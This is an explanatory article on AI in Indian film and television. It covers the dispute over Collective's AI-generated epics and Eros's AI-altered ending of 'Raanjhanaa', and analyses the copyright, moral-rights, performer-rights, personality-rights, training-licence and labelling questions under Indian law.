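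AI may have contributed to job losses in American film and television, but the job figures don't show how much. Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. The strikes stopped work for months in that period. Studios also cut their output and moved productions to places with better subsidies, which is why the DGA got studio executives to promise to lobby for a federal tax incentive.

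### Kashyap and Motwane against Collective

Collective's announcement of "Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal" in August 2025 angered two prominent Hindi directors. Dawn's *Bollywood reels as AI rewrites endings and reimagines epics* (2025) reported that Vikramaditya Motwane wrote on social media, "Who needs writers and directors when it’s ‘Made in AI’?" Anurag Kashyap also publicly criticised Subramaniam. According to The Hollywood Reporter India, he warned that the venture threatens the interests of artists and creators in the Hindi film industry.

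The criticism was sharper because the producer, Collective, is a talent agency. Its clients pay it to find them work and defend their interests, a duty that an ordinary studio does not have. By making films without actors on screen, it is creating a substitute for the people it represents.

A talent agency can have a conflict of interest with its clients if it also produces films with generated characters. If an agency earns a 10% commission on an actor's ₹10 crore fee, it makes ₹1 crore when a producer hires the actor. If the agency produces the film itself with a generated character, it gives up that commission but saves the ₹10 crore fee. It may still act honourably towards the actor, but it can now gain from a film that doesn't hire them.

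Subramaniam in effect answered Motwane's point by saying that the writers' room and directing team don't change. That may reassure writers and directors, but not the actors and crews whose work the method replaces.

His answer to Kashyap was more combative. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that he had "no room" for "armchair activists" and asked what the critics were doing to help the film business make money. Kashyap later conceded part of the economic argument. He told Reuters that Indian cinema was "purely business" and that studios would use AI for mythological films, but he complained about the lack of guardrails.

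Subramaniam also promised, "I'm going to end up making my clients more money". He tells actors to imagine working 700 days a year. In his example, a digital version of an actor records the greetings for every radio station, and the actor still gets paid. He suggested that AI could make an actor "ageless".

The 700 days of work a year could be good for a star, but if a famous actor's replica appears in twice as many advertisements, some of those would otherwise have gone to less famous, cheaper actors. Collective represents some of India's biggest stars, so it could keep its promise to many of its clients while actors as a whole earned less.

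He defended the technology by comparing it to music. He said that composers such as R.D. Burman used to hire orchestras of 80 or 90 players until software replaced them, and that nobody complained about the violinists. Collective's own AI band, Trilok, has two composers behind it. The orchestra example shows that an art form can survive automation and that audiences may not mind. It also supports Kashyap's fear, because most of those players weren't needed again.

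Other directors take positions between the two sides. In the report Dawn published, Shakun Batra, who made a series of short films with Google's tools, told the news agency AFP that AI shouldn't replace human expression and that the best future would combine the two. Shekhar Kapur, who directed "Elizabeth", argued that AI would destroy only filmmakers whose work is predictable. He called it a democratic technology because few Indians can afford film school, and he plans to open an AI film school in Dharavi, a Mumbai slum. His argument is strongest for people who have never had a chance to make films. It is weaker for costume assistants and dubbing artists, who could lose their jobs however original the director is.

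American writers have faced a version of the talent-agency conflict and addressed it with a rule unrelated to AI. After a dispute that began in 2019, the WGA made the big agencies accept a 20% limit on their ownership of production companies, so that agents would have less to gain from underpaying their own clients. Collective owns all of its AI studio, Galleri5, so under a similar rule it would have to sell most of the studio or stop representing writers.

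## Consent, copyright and the changed ending of "Raanjhanaa"

In August 2025 the Indian studio Eros re-released its 2013 hit "Raanjhanaa" in Tamil with a happy ending made with AI. The director, Aanand L. Rai, and the lead actor, Dhanush, objected. The American actors' union contract requires consent for changes like this. Indian actors and directors have to rely on their individual contracts and on copyright law, which gives producers most of the control.

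### A new ending without a reshoot

In the original film, Kundan, played by Dhanush, dies in hospital after a shooting at a political rally. In the version released in cinemas on 1 August 2025 under the Tamil title "Ambikapathy", he opens his eyes and his lover smiles through her tears. *Lights, Camera Alter* (Vij and Ganesh, 2025) calls the actors' new smiles "eerie".

Rai called the change "artistic vandalism", according to SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025). Dhanush wrote that it had "stripped the film of its very soul" and that Eros went ahead despite his "clear objection". Eros replied that its representative had discussed the changes with Dhanush's team and received no formal objection before the release, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* (2025). Both accounts can be true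 if Dhanush objected informally.

Eros called the new version "a creative reimagining, not a replacement" in The Free Press Journal's *Eros Denies Aanand L Rai's Claims Over Raanjhanaa AI-Generated Ending*, and compared it to anniversary editions and alternate cuts. Vij and Ganesh answer that the original film-makers usually agree to such editions, which tend to restore ideas they had left out. Eros argues more convincingly that the original is still widely available, so nobody has lost the tragic ending.

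AI let Eros make a new ending without the actors' participation and at lower cost. To film one, Eros would have needed Dhanush and his co-star Sonam Kapoor, both twelve years older, and either could have refused. At the price and rate of discarded clips assumed earlier for "Mahabharat", the clips for a five-minute ending would cost only about ₹2.2–2.9 lakh. Sound, editing and marketing would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a new film.

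### Ticket sales and 3,000 old films

PVR Inox told Reuters that it sold 35% of the available tickets for the Tamil version in August 2025. That was 12 percentage points above the 2025 average, which was therefore 23%.

This is a good result, but occupancy doesn't measure how much money the film made. A re-release with 10,000 available seats would sell 3,500 tickets at 35% occupancy, while a new film with 100,000 seats would sell 23,000 at 23%. A cinema chain can also raise an old film's occupancy by scheduling only a few shows in places where its star is popular, and Dhanush is a major Tamil star.

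The figure doesn't show that viewers preferred the happy ending either. Some may have come because they loved the film, and others because the argument made them curious. In the AFP report that Dawn published, Rai said fans had supported the unchanged version. Eros doesn't seem to have published any comparison of ticket sales for the two endings.

Eros's group chief executive, Pradeep Dwivedi, told Reuters in April 2026 that the studio was reviewing its 3,000-title catalogue "to identify candidates for AI-assisted adaptation". He called the plan a revenue opportunity and a "creative renewal strategy". The annual operating revenue of Eros's Indian unit, Eros International, had fallen 44%, The Business Standard reported.

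Eros may alter only some of the 3,000 films it reviews. If one in a hundred proved suitable, it would alter 30. It is unclear how many it has chosen since April, or whether they would all get new endings. The legal checks could also cost more than the clips. If checking the contracts for each title cost ₹50,000, a figure invented for illustration, checking the whole catalogue would cost ₹15 crore.

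### The producer as author

*The Copyright Act, 1957*, as published by India Code, treats a film's producer as its author and, in most cases, the first owner of its copyright. It defines the producer as the person who takes "the initiative and responsibility" for making the film. Eros says that it alone financed and produced "Raanjhanaa", and Rai accepts that Eros owns it. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that Eros could release the film and make more money from it, but asked why the company would "tamper" with it.

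Authors have moral rights under section 57 of the Act even after selling the copyright, so ownership doesn't completely settle the matter. An author has the right to be credited, and can ask a court to stop a distortion of the work or claim damages for it if it would harm the author's honour or reputation.

Vij and Ganesh conclude that Rai can't use section 57 because the Act doesn't recognise a director as an author. Bar and Bench's legal column *Remake or rip-off* disagrees, arguing that moral rights are separate from copyright, so a director has them without being the legal author. Tabla's *AI-edited Raanjhanaa re-release sparks industry backlash over creative rights* says that Indian courts have sometimes recognised directors' moral rights after a transfer of economic rights.

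The Act's wording favours Eros. Section 57 gives moral rights to "the author of a work", and the Act defines a film's author as the producer. Eros claims to hold the film's moral rights itself, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Raanjhanaa AI-ending row*. If that is correct, the company that changed the film is also the one entitled to object to changes in it. Rai's best argument is that the court should avoid this strange result by protecting the person whose reputation depends on the film.

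A 2010 amendment bill would have helped Rai by making the principal director a joint author. Opponents argued that directors don't bear a producer's financial risk or legal liability, and that a film may have several people called directors. Vij and Ganesh reply that the industry knows who the principal director is, and that the United Kingdom treats the producer and principal director as joint authors. India dropped the proposal, so a court that sided with Rai would be giving directors something lawmakers had considered and left out.

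The screenwriter may have a stronger case than the director. A screenplay is a separate literary work, and its writer, as an author under the Act, keeps the rights in section 57 even after selling the copyright. Himanshu Sharma, who wrote "Raanjhanaa", could argue that Kundan's death is essential to the story and that audiences will blame him for the new ending. He would still have to show harm to his reputation, and he doesn't appear to have sued.

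### What Dhanush could argue

Actors have their own rights under sections 38 to 38B. Section 38 protects a performance for fifty years, counted from the start of the year after the performance. Section 38A gives the performer control over recording it, copying it and showing it to the public. But an actor who agrees in writing to appear in a film can't object to the producer's use of those rights "in the same film" unless the contract provides otherwise. The actor is still entitled to royalties for commercial use.

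Dhanush could argue that a film in which Kundan survives is not the same film. Eros's public defence supports this argument, because the company describes "Ambikapathy" as an alternate edition that leaves the original untouched. Eros could answer that most of the scenes are identical and that producers have always recut films without asking every actor again.

Section 38B gives performers moral rights, so Dhanush can object to a distortion of his performance that would harm his reputation. Under the Act, cutting part of a performance to edit or shorten the recording doesn't count as harmful, and neither does a change made for purely technical reasons. Bringing a dead character back to life clearly falls outside these exceptions. But proving harm could be difficult, since viewers may think no less of an actor after a happy ending. Vij and Ganesh criticise the requirement to prove harm because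 a producer can change the meaning of a performance without damaging the actor's reputation.

The Act's definition of a performance, which covers a presentation "made live" by a performer, creates another difficulty. If Eros's software altered recorded frames of Dhanush's deathbed scene, it modified a performance he gave. But Eros could argue that any shots the software generated entirely contain no performance of his to distort. An actor's protection might then be weakest where AI replaces the most acting. Dhanush could reply that his performance spans the whole film and that a new last scene changes all of it.

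Dhanush might also rely on a rule about new technology. Since June 2012, a transfer of copyright hasn't covered a "medium or mode of exploitation" that was not in commercial use when the parties signed, unless the contract specifically mentioned it. Section 39A extends this rule to performers' rights. Nobody was selling AI-altered endings when Dhanush made "Raanjhanaa". Eros could answer that it exploited the film in cinemas, which are not a new medium, and that AI was only a production tool.

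If courts treat an AI-altered version as a new mode of exploitation, Eros may need fresh permission from many actors in its catalogue whose contracts don't mention AI. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to contracts signed before June 2012. If courts treat AI as a production tool, Eros can avoid most of those negotiations.

### Signing moral rights away

According to SpicyIP, Eros says that the existing contracts contain waivers of moral rights and insists that Rai gave up his. The contracts don't seem to be public. If such waivers are valid, a studio can prevent years of disputes by including one paragraph in a contract.

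Section 57 neither allows nor forbids a waiver. Eros can point to a 2012 amendment elsewhere in the Act, which bars writers and composers from waiving their share of certain royalties and voids any agreement to do so. Parliament amended section 57 in the same law but added no similar ban there, which suggests that it didn't intend one.

The counter-argument is that the right in section 57 applies "independently of the author's copyright" and remains after the copyright is sold, so it protects the person and not only the property. If studios could remove it with a standard clause, most writers would have to sign, and the right would help only those famous enough to refuse.

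The Madras High Court accepted something close to this view in November 2025. It temporarily barred the makers of "Dude" from using altered versions of two songs by the composer Ilaiyaraaja, and treated the section 57 right as one an author can't waive, according to *When Stature Becomes Substance*. The parties then settled, which let the film-makers keep using the songs for ₹50 lakh.

The order helps writers and composers more than it helps Rai. It was temporary, the settlement ended the dispute before a full trial, and the Act expressly names composers as authors of their music. Still, ₹50 lakh is roughly 20 times the estimated price of the clips for a five-minute ending, so one successful objection could wipe out the profit from an altered re-release.

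In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*, Rai supported a consent clause in film contracts as a solution. He said elsewhere that he had learnt to be careful when signing. The Week's *Eros responds to Aanand L Rai's statement* (2025) quotes him advising other film-makers to learn from the case.

Suppose an altered re-release costs ₹50 lakh to make and market, and earns the studio ₹1 crore after cinemas take their share. Paying the director and two actors ₹10 lakh each for consent would cut the profit from ₹50 lakh to ₹20 lakh. If any of them refused, there would be no re-release. Consent would therefore be a bigger problem for a studio altering its old films than for the producer of a new one, who can obtain it before spending much money.

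### The lawsuits so far

No court appears to have ruled on the new ending by early December 2026. National Herald's *A question of integrity in the time of AI* reported in 2025 that Rai and Dhanush were considering legal action, but there is no clear sign that either sued.

In January 2026 Eros sued Rai and his company in the Bombay High Court for ₹84 crore over "Tere Ishk Mein", according to Film Information's *EROS FILES RS. 84-CRORE COPYRIGHT SUIT AGAINST AANAND L. RAI* (2026). Eros alleges that they promoted the film, which also stars Dhanush, as a "spiritual sequel" to "Raanjhanaa" without permission. The defendants include Sharma, the music company T-Series and Netflix's Indian business, according to NDTV's *Aanand L Rai Reacts To Rs 84 Crore Lawsuit Filed By Eros*. Rai responded that "such things keep happening" in business, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai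 Addresses ₹84 Crore Lawsuit Filed By Eros* (2026).

There seems to be no public ruling in that case yet, and a ruling might not address the AI ending. Eros is asking the court to protect Kundan's story from imitation while claiming the right to change its ending. These positions are legally consistent because both rest on Eros's ownership. Eros and Rai's company are also in a corporate governance dispute before a company-law tribunal, and the parties could settle all their disputes together without resolving the question about AI.

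On 31 July 2026 the Madras High Court refused to block an AI-enhanced version of "Kochadaiiyaan", the motion-capture film that flopped in 2014. Thyagarajan explained in *Madras High Court refuses to restrain release of AI-enhanced version* that the company trying to stop it had a long-running financial dispute with the producer. The decision shows that a studio may face claims from old creditors when it revives a film, but it didn't concern moral rights, so it doesn't answer the question either.

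### Stars' faces and voices

Courts have been much clearer about strangers who copy celebrities. Indian judges protect a famous person's name, image and voice as personality rights, which they have developed largely case by case. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) describes orders that barred AI imitations of the actor Anil Kapoor, a chatbot that copied the actor Jackie Shroff's manner, and misuse of the singer Arijit Singh's identity. In October 2026 the actress Samantha Ruth Prabhu won a similar order from the Bombay High Court, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Samantha Ruth Prabhu wins big in Bombay High Court* (2026).

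These orders make it risky to generate a star's likeness without permission. They would be less useful against Eros, which owned the film it changed and had a contract with Dhanush, so a court would first have to decide what he had agreed to. Vij and Ganesh argue that the protection Singh won against voice cloning should also cover actors whose producers alter their performances, but no court seems to have ruled that it does.

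Licensing a star's face can use up much of what AI saves. In the earlier hypothetical example, a ₹40 crore star fee cut the saving from 67% to 48%. A studio that generates Hanuman avoids this cost, as long as the character doesn't resemble an actor who has played him.

Film-makers can also face legal trouble when they portray a real person. On 6 November 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled that the film "Doosra" violated the personality rights of Sourav Ganguly, a former captain of India's cricket team. It ordered the producers to deposit ₹2 crore, according to *Doosra movie infringes Sourav Ganguly's personality rights* (Jha). The judge found Ganguly so central to the story that the producers couldn't feasibly cut the offending parts. *Delhi High Court Directs 'Doosra' Makers To Add Disclaimer* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the film must also carry disclaimers at the start and end.

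The case doesn't appear to involve AI, but the same rights would apply to an AI-generated cricketer. The ₹2 crore deposit is a tenth of the average amount Abundantia and invideo have for each AI film. A studio can use AI to replace a face cheaply, but if the writers built the plot around that person, it would have to remake much of the film.

### Who owns an AI-generated film

Indian law is fairly favourable to studios that want to own their AI-generated work. In August 2026 the Copyright Office ruled on a picture that the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler had credited to his AI system, DABUS. The registrar, Unnat P. Pandit, held that an AI system can't be an author but that AI-generated work can be original enough for copyright, according to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.

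The Act treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of computer-generated pictures, text and music. Pandit decided that this person was Thaler, who had built the system and chosen its training material, but rejected the application because Thaler refused to name himself as the author.

A whole film is a simpler case because its author is the producer, whichever tools the crew used. The Act's definition of a film covers moving images recorded "by any method", and the Act explicitly requires pictures, text and music to be original, but not films. Collective or its partners therefore probably own the copyright in "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh", depending on their contracts.

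A studio can lose this protection if its video model copies another work too closely. A film has no copyright in India if a substantial part of it infringes another work. If a model filled a battle sequence with recognisable shots from someone else's epic, the producer could face a lawsuit and find it harder to act against pirates. Checking for copied images makes quality control more expensive, but regenerating a few suspicious shots is much cheaper than withdrawing a finished film.

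Collective also wants to reuse its characters in games and merchandise, so it needs to own the individual designs. A company generally owns what its employees create in their jobs, but it should have freelancers assign their rights in writing. The DABUS decision leaves some doubt about who "causes" a picture when one company builds the model and another writes the prompt. Pandit's emphasis on the "mastermind" behind a work seems to favour the studio, at least when its artists supply sketches and detailed instructions.

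Ownership protects the income a studio needs to recover its production costs, especially from licensing and re-releases, but it doesn't reduce those costs. That income may be less secure abroad. The US Copyright Office refused to register the same DABUS picture because no human had created it, so an Indian studio could own an image in India but struggle to protect it in the United States.

### Paying for training data

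India hasn't decided whether AI companies must pay for the works they use to train their models. In December 2025 the government's industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence, according to Bar and Bench's *IPR and the impact of AI on artists and creative industries*. AI companies would have to pay to train on copyrighted works, but could do so whether or not the owners agreed. The government said a second paper would follow by February 2026. It still wasn't ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

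In July 2026, the Delhi High Court gave AI companies an early victory when Justice Amit Bansal refused to grant the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. He found that storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT was probably lawful under the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception (Kaushik, 2026, *Training ChatGPT on Copyrighted Works Prima Facie Protected Under Indian Copyright Act*). He counted the training as "private or personal use, including research" (SCC Online, *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training*).

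That is a generous description of what a large company does to build a commercial product, and a later court may disagree. The European Commission's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned only a temporary injunction. Bansal found that ANI hadn't shown that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. A film studio might have better evidence if a video model generated one of its characters or a famous shot. He also held that ANI could sue in Delhi even though OpenAI's servers are in the United States, so foreign companies can't assume that Indian courts have no jurisdiction over them.

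A training licence would probably reduce studios' savings only slightly. At the higher estimate used earlier, the clips for a 100-episode "Mahabharat" would cost ₹8.6–11.5 crore. If a licence raised the price of clips by 5%, the increase would be ₹43–58 lakh, less than 0.4% of the ₹150–200 crore that Subramaniam gave for a conventional version.

Some studios could gain from such a licence. Eros owns thousands of films that could be used to train a video model, so it might collect payments as a copyright owner while paying slightly more for clips. A young AI studio with no catalogue would pay the higher price and collect nothing. Actors and directors might also receive nothing, depending on their contracts and on how the government divided the money.

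### Labels on AI content

India's labelling rules mainly affect online platforms. Amendments to the country's information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require platforms to clearly label AI-generated or AI-altered video and audio that people could mistake for the real thing. Large social media services must also ask users to declare such material when they upload it. Routine editing, such as colour correction, is exempt.

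The government wrote these rules with deepfakes in mind. A trailer that shows a living actor doing something he never did is close to what they target, while a scene of a monkey god carrying a mountain is less likely to mislead viewers. The rules don't cover cinema screenings, and it is less clear how they apply to a streaming service that shows its own programmes.

Labelling a film's use of AI costs a studio almost nothing. The larger risk is losing revenue from viewers who dislike AI. Eros says it labelled "Ambikapathy" transparently, so the film's ticket sales are weak evidence that a label doesn't drive viewers away.
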